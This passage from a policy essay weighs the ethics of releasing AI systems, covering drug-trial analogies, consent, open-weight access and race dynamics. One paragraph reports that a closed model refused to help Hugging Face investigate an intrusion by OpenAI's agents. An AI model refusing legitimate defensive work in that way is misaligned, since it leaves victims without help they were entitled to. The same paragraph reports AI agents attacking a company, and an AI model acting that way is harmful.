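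He also calls iterative deployment "utterly empty as a safety measure", which goes too far. OpenAI changed its training and tests after GPT-3's customers misused the model, and again after the sycophantic update to GPT-4o. But learning from a release does not settle whether people consented to it.

Defenders of release reply that some effects appear only at scale. Drug regulators know this too, as Mizrahi acknowledges, and studies continue after a drug is approved. Small drug trials can miss rare side effects, just as OpenAI's simulations can miss rare faults. The problem is harder with AI because some effects depend on everyone using it. A trial with 3,000 volunteers could show whether a chatbot makes them lonelier, but not how the value of photographs as court evidence changes when anyone can fake one.

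This reply justifies watching closely after release, but not skipping the earlier stages, which are compulsory for a drug. Researchers could also test some collective effects before a general release, for instance by giving a new tool to every pupil in 50 schools and to none in 50 others.

The drug comparison fits AI badly in other ways. A trial can measure whether a drug works for its stated purpose, and the pill on sale ten years later is the same one that was tested. A general-purpose model has no single purpose to test, and by the end of a trial lasting several years, nobody would still be using it. Regulators would mostly have to approve kinds of use, or a company's testing methods, rather than individual models.

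The comparison with new drugs is too favorable to AI companies in one respect. A patient who takes a new drug bears most of the risk herself, but the women in Grok's pictures may never have used Grok. Informed volunteers cannot consent for them. Van de Poel's answer, approval by a legitimate public body, seems better here, because a legislature can at least decide which risks some people may impose on others.

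### What it costs to withhold a system

Delaying an AI system's release can also harm people, just as patients can die waiting for a drug that later proves safe. When Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, French President Emmanuel Macron called for wider access. Al Majalla's *The G7 grapples with the politics of AI access* explains the French concern that keeping such a model from allies leaves their energy, water and health networks less well defended.

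Hugging Face ran into a related problem while OpenAI's agents were attacking it in July 2026. The company said that a closed model had refused to help with its investigation, and that it could detect the intrusion only by using a Chinese open-weight model, according to Perrigo (2026), in *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI*. The closed model's developer had presumably meant its restrictions to stop attackers, but here they kept the victim from using the model to investigate the attack.

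That is a strong argument for giving defenders access, but a weaker one for giving everybody access. A closed developer could have vetted Hugging Face in advance, as OpenAI now vets some security experts. Opponents of open release also point out that attackers adapt faster than defenders. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* gives the example of a ransomware gang, which can change its tactics in a week, while a hospital can't. If both receive the same model on the same day, the gang will benefit more from it for quite some time.

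### Whether release uses up the time it buys

The most awkward objection is that releasing a model makes the next one arrive sooner. OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, describes the company's business as a flywheel in which better models attract users and revenue, and the revenue pays for the computing power to build the next generation. He means this as good news for the company, but it gives a hospital less time to adapt before the next release.

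Release also spurs competitors. Google announced its chatbot Bard about ten weeks after ChatGPT came out, and Anthropic had held back the first Claude partly to avoid setting off such a race. Rivals can also train their own models on a public model's answers, a technique called distillation, which helps open-weight developers catch up and so makes the adaptation buffer end sooner.

Releasing a system could leave people worse prepared even though they learn from it. Suppose hospitals need 12 months to get ready for a new capability if they can only read about it, but 8 months if they can use it. Without a release, the next capability arrives after 14 months, so hospitals are ready two months early. If the release attracts enough money and competition that the next capability arrives after 7 months, they are ready one month late.

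In Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, warns that rapid development of AGI is leading to corner-cutting and risks catastrophic accidents, misuse or violent conflict. Sarah Kreps, by contrast, argues in the same collection that faster progress could make the world more stable, because much of the danger comes from a long period in which states are unsure how close their rivals are to AGI and may miscalculate. But her argument concerns relations between states, and shortening that period would not help a school or a hospital.

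OpenAI also replied in its 2023 plan that if developers held back while chips kept improving, someone could later use all the accumulated computing power at once, and capabilities would jump. Building and releasing sooner, it argued, would make progress smoother. The argument has some merit, but it assumes that the computing power would have accumulated anyway. Companies buy so many chips largely because AI products sell, or because the companies expect them to.

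There is no way to test how much ChatGPT's release in 2022 accelerated the field. Another release now would probably accelerate it less, because several companies are already racing and would continue if one of them stopped. A single company that withheld a model would thus give society little extra time to adapt, while an agreement among all the leading developers could give it much more. Releasing a model only to defenders is a compromise. It brings in less money than a public launch and gives rivals fewer answers to copy, but schools, courts and the public get no practice with the model.
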